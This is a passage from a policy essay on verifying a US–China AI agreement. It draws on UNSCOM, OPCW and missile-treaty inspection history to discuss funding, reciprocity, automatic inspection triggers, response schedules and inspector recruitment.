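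The last row, on funding, matters. From 1996 UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's permitted oil sales, so Iraq paid for its own inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, depends on its members for money. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and planned to pause operations in December. An AI inspectorate with only two members could lose half its income if one stopped paying.

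### Reciprocity, chips and the fear of surprise

The best precedent for reciprocity is the 1987 missile treaty. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe this arrangement in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Neither country had defeated the other, but each could expect that if it expelled the other's inspectors, its own would be expelled in return.

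Reciprocity achieved much less in the visits to Soviet biological sites than under the missile treaty, as Moscow used its return visits to make accusations. The two sides of the missile treaty were also roughly balanced, which is not true in AI. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so equal access would reveal more about the United States than about other countries.

Control of chip supply is the closest equivalent to the oil sanctions. The United States could sell China more advanced chips in return for monitoring, and stop deliveries after a violation. But China would have to believe that compliance would be rewarded. Iraq often complained that inspectors would always want more, and that inspections only served to prolong sanctions. China could easily suspect the same of export controls, which the United States tightened just before the two presidents met in November 2026,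 according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

This pressure also works in only one direction, and it will weaken as China makes more of its own chips. China can apply pressure of its own mainly through rare earths, which it put under export controls in 2025 in response to American tariffs, as Wu (2026) notes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Both countries already use these tools in trade disputes, so a government that wanted to punish an AI violation might already have imposed the penalty for another reason.

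An agreement based on a shared fear of surprise needs no outside enforcer. If each country values warning of what the other is building, a country that breaks the agreement risks losing that warning, because the other may stop reporting. According to Daley, this depends largely on both countries doubting that a temporary lead would last.

The opposing case is that the prize for cheating may be too large. In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's model, the deal is worth S = 10, and cheating costs k = 1 and succeeds with probability λ = 0.1. Even if the other side notices every failed attempt, the deal holds only if the gain from success, G, satisfies

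S ≥ λG − k, so 10 ≥ 0.1G − 1, which means G ≤ 110.

If a lasting lead were worth more than 110, better detection alone could not preserve the deal. Detecting an attempt early enough to stop it can help, because that lowers the chance of success, λ. If λ fell to 0.02, the deal would hold as long as the value of the lead, G, was no more than 550. A longer-lasting lead would require a faster response.

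In September 2026, Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government behaves this way if it expects to stay ahead and values its lead. On present evidence, mutual interest is probably enough for exchanging information but not for inspections. It could become enough for inspections if American leaders grew less sure of their lead, or more worried about accidents that would harm both countries.

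### Why states do not use their right to challenge

No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention used its right to request a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No party appears to have used it since.

Sudan is the obvious recent candidate. In September 2026 the Washington Post described documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions, and former OPCW officials called for an investigation into suspected chlorine use, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Sudan denies using chemical weapons. By late November some states had asked it for explanations under the treaty article that also provides for challenge inspections, and the OPCW had offered technical help, Sputnik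 reported in *禁止化學武器組織提議協助蘇丹調查化武相關報道* (2026).

One obstacle is the need for an accuser. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) explains that its staff cannot begin an investigation themselves. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states tend not to invoke challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. An accuser may also have to reveal how it got its information, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The accused state can also respond with its own accusation, as the Soviet Union did.

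States have never used their right to request a challenge inspection, but they have asked the OPCW for less confrontational missions, including in Syria, Britain, Malaysia and Ukraine. The challenge procedure may have encouraged some states to accept these alternatives, though its record cannot show this.

Disuse causes practical problems. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies its teams could use, though the treaty requires members to provide both. These gaps could delay a short-notice inspection by days.

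Making an accusation would be even harder under the reference agreement, because it has only two parties and each depends on the other for trade. The agreement has one advantage over the chemical treaty, which is that its secretariat could request access without waiting for a government to make an accusation. But the two governments would run the secretariat jointly, so officials from the suspected country might delay the request.

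### Triggers that need no accuser

To get around this, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. Their study came out of a two-day workshop at Uppsala University in April 2026. It uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases and use inspectors from an institution in 4.9 per cent. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. These figures describe what governments chose and do not measure how well it worked. Mechanisms in the same treaty are not independent, so the 99 cases are weaker evidence than 99 independent ones would be. Still, a two-party agreement with its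 own secretariat would be unusual.

The study recommends a new multilateral organisation. It would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when the data look wrong, when a state asks, or on routine visits to the most important sites. The authors leave open how sensitive the triggers should be, but false alarms could decide whether the scheme survives. Suppose a system checks 200 declared data centres every week and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. It would order

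200 × 52 × 0.01 = 104

needless inspections a year. If there were one real violation a year and the system caught it nine times out of ten, fewer than one inspection in a hundred would find anything. Each visit could expose secrets, and opponents of the agreement would have 104 examples of harassment to cite.

A less sensitive trigger would cause fewer false alarms but miss more violations, so it would be better to respond in stages. An alarm could first require the operator to release specified records, and inspectors would visit only if the records did not explain the alarm. If the records resolved 95 per cent of false alarms, about five needless inspections a year would remain. A cheating operator might also set off harmless alarms on purpose until both governments agreed to relax the trigger, so the rules would need to treat repeated alarms at one site as a problem in themselves.

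Automatic triggers work best at sites that monitors already watch. A suspicious satellite photograph of an unknown building or a tip from an employee requires human judgement. Even when a trigger requires an inspection at a declared site, the guards can still refuse to let inspectors in.

### Weeks instead of years

UNSCOM needed more than four years to get Iraq's first admission, although many inspectors and Security Council members had expected the whole job to take about a year. The delay was tolerable because Al Hakam stayed where it was, so inspectors could still return to the factory and have it demolished.

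An undeclared training run leaves inspectors much less time. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and a site ten times as large could do so in about three days. Copying the weights could then take minutes.

Suppose analysts identify the smaller site on the tenth day of the run. The secretariat takes three days to check the evidence, the accused government has five days to explain, and inspectors need two days to get inside. They arrive on day 20, when the run is about 69 per cent complete and can still be stopped. At the larger site, the run would have finished a week before the analysts noticed anything, so no faster diplomatic procedure could have stopped it.

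Daley writes that an agreement that detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The other country could still use that information to prepare its defences or speed up its own work. The remedy would be weaker than in Iraq. Inspectors could remove the chips, the nearest equivalent of Al Hakam's fermenters, but could not confirm that the government had deleted every copy of the weights.

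At declared data centres, sensors could raise an alarm within hours, and the operator could pause the suspicious work while both sides examined it. A quick response at a hidden site depends on finding the site before the training run starts, for example by noticing missing chips.

### What the two countries would have to agree beforehand

In Iraq, the Security Council often decided how to respond only after a dispute had begun, which gave Iraq time to divide the Council's members. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would have no higher authority to appeal to, so each would need responses it could carry out alone. Both would have to know in advance what those responses were.

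Daley calls for monitoring during training, a rapid challenge process and consequences that increase in steps, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. The following schedule shows one way this could work.

| Event | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A sensor fails at a declared site** | The operator switches off the affected chips | Until recording resumes |
| **Monitors see unexplained work** | The operator pauses it and releases the relevant records | 24 hours |
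| **The records do not explain it** | Inspectors enter under managed access | 48 hours |
| **A state refuses access** | The other state may stop its own declarations | Immediately |
| **Inspectors confirm an undeclared run** | The violator gives up use of the chips, accepts closer inspection and loses agreed trade benefits | Fixed in the treaty |

The first responses to an alarm have to be easy to reverse, because many alarms will be false. Later penalties have to be severe enough that a government would not accept them in exchange for a better model. If the only penalty were to end the whole agreement, the injured country might ignore small violations to keep the warning that the agreement still provided.

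The schedule would also need a way to change. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. This complicates UNMOVIC's advice to write a specific mandate, because specific rules go out of date faster. The two governments could fix the rights of access in the treaty and let technical experts revise the measurements on set dates. They would also need to decide which rules apply if the experts cannot agree. Otherwise, either country could block every revision.

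### Finding and keeping inspectors

Governments lent UNSCOM some of their best experts, especially in the early years, and paid them. Later they tended to send less experienced people. New inspectors spent much of their time learning about sites and people their predecessors already knew. Iraq could also claim that the inspectors served their own governments first.

UNMOVIC instead employed most of its staff directly. It trained them for several weeks and kept a list of qualified inspectors from more than 50 countries. It had two years to prepare before its inspections began, while UNSCOM had started almost immediately. Even so, UNMOVIC found it hard to recruit specialists such as fermenter experts and missile engineers.

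AI specialists would be even harder to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on the most advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors paid $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, more than half of the OPCW's budget. Technicians could count chips and check seals, but some inspectors would need enough expertise to recognise when a developer's explanation of its training records makes no sense, as UNSCOM's specialists did when Iraq said it had bought growth media for hospitals.

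AI companies could lend engineers, but the inspectorate would then face the same doubts about loyalty as UNSCOM. Keeping good people is also difficult. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which it says makes it harder to maintain the right mix of skills. In November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors, and the OPCW reports a noticeable improvement. Under a similar limit, AI inspectors who had seen two countries' training methods would regularly leave to look for work, and their most likely employers would be the companies they had inspected and those companies' rivals. The inspectorate would need rules on where they could work next, and probably enough money to compensate them for any waiting period.

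### Where governments stood in early December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but neither has publicly committed to anything like the reference agreement. After a summit in Washington in September, both announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release.

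Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reports. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, they also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this will work. That promise would be extremely hard to verify, because the difference between a human decision and an automatic approval may exist only inside a military command system that outsiders cannot enter.

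Each government chooses what to report through an incident channel, so the channel does not verify compliance. It could still become the first step in a response schedule, because a government that saw something suspicious could ask the other about it within hours. Exchanges about testing could also lead to joint trials of monitoring equipment. If the trials used harmless models, they would reveal little about either country's best models.

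In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not bind their employers or any government. The US and China could start work on such tools without first agreeing on a limit, a compute threshold or a right to inspect each other's data centres.
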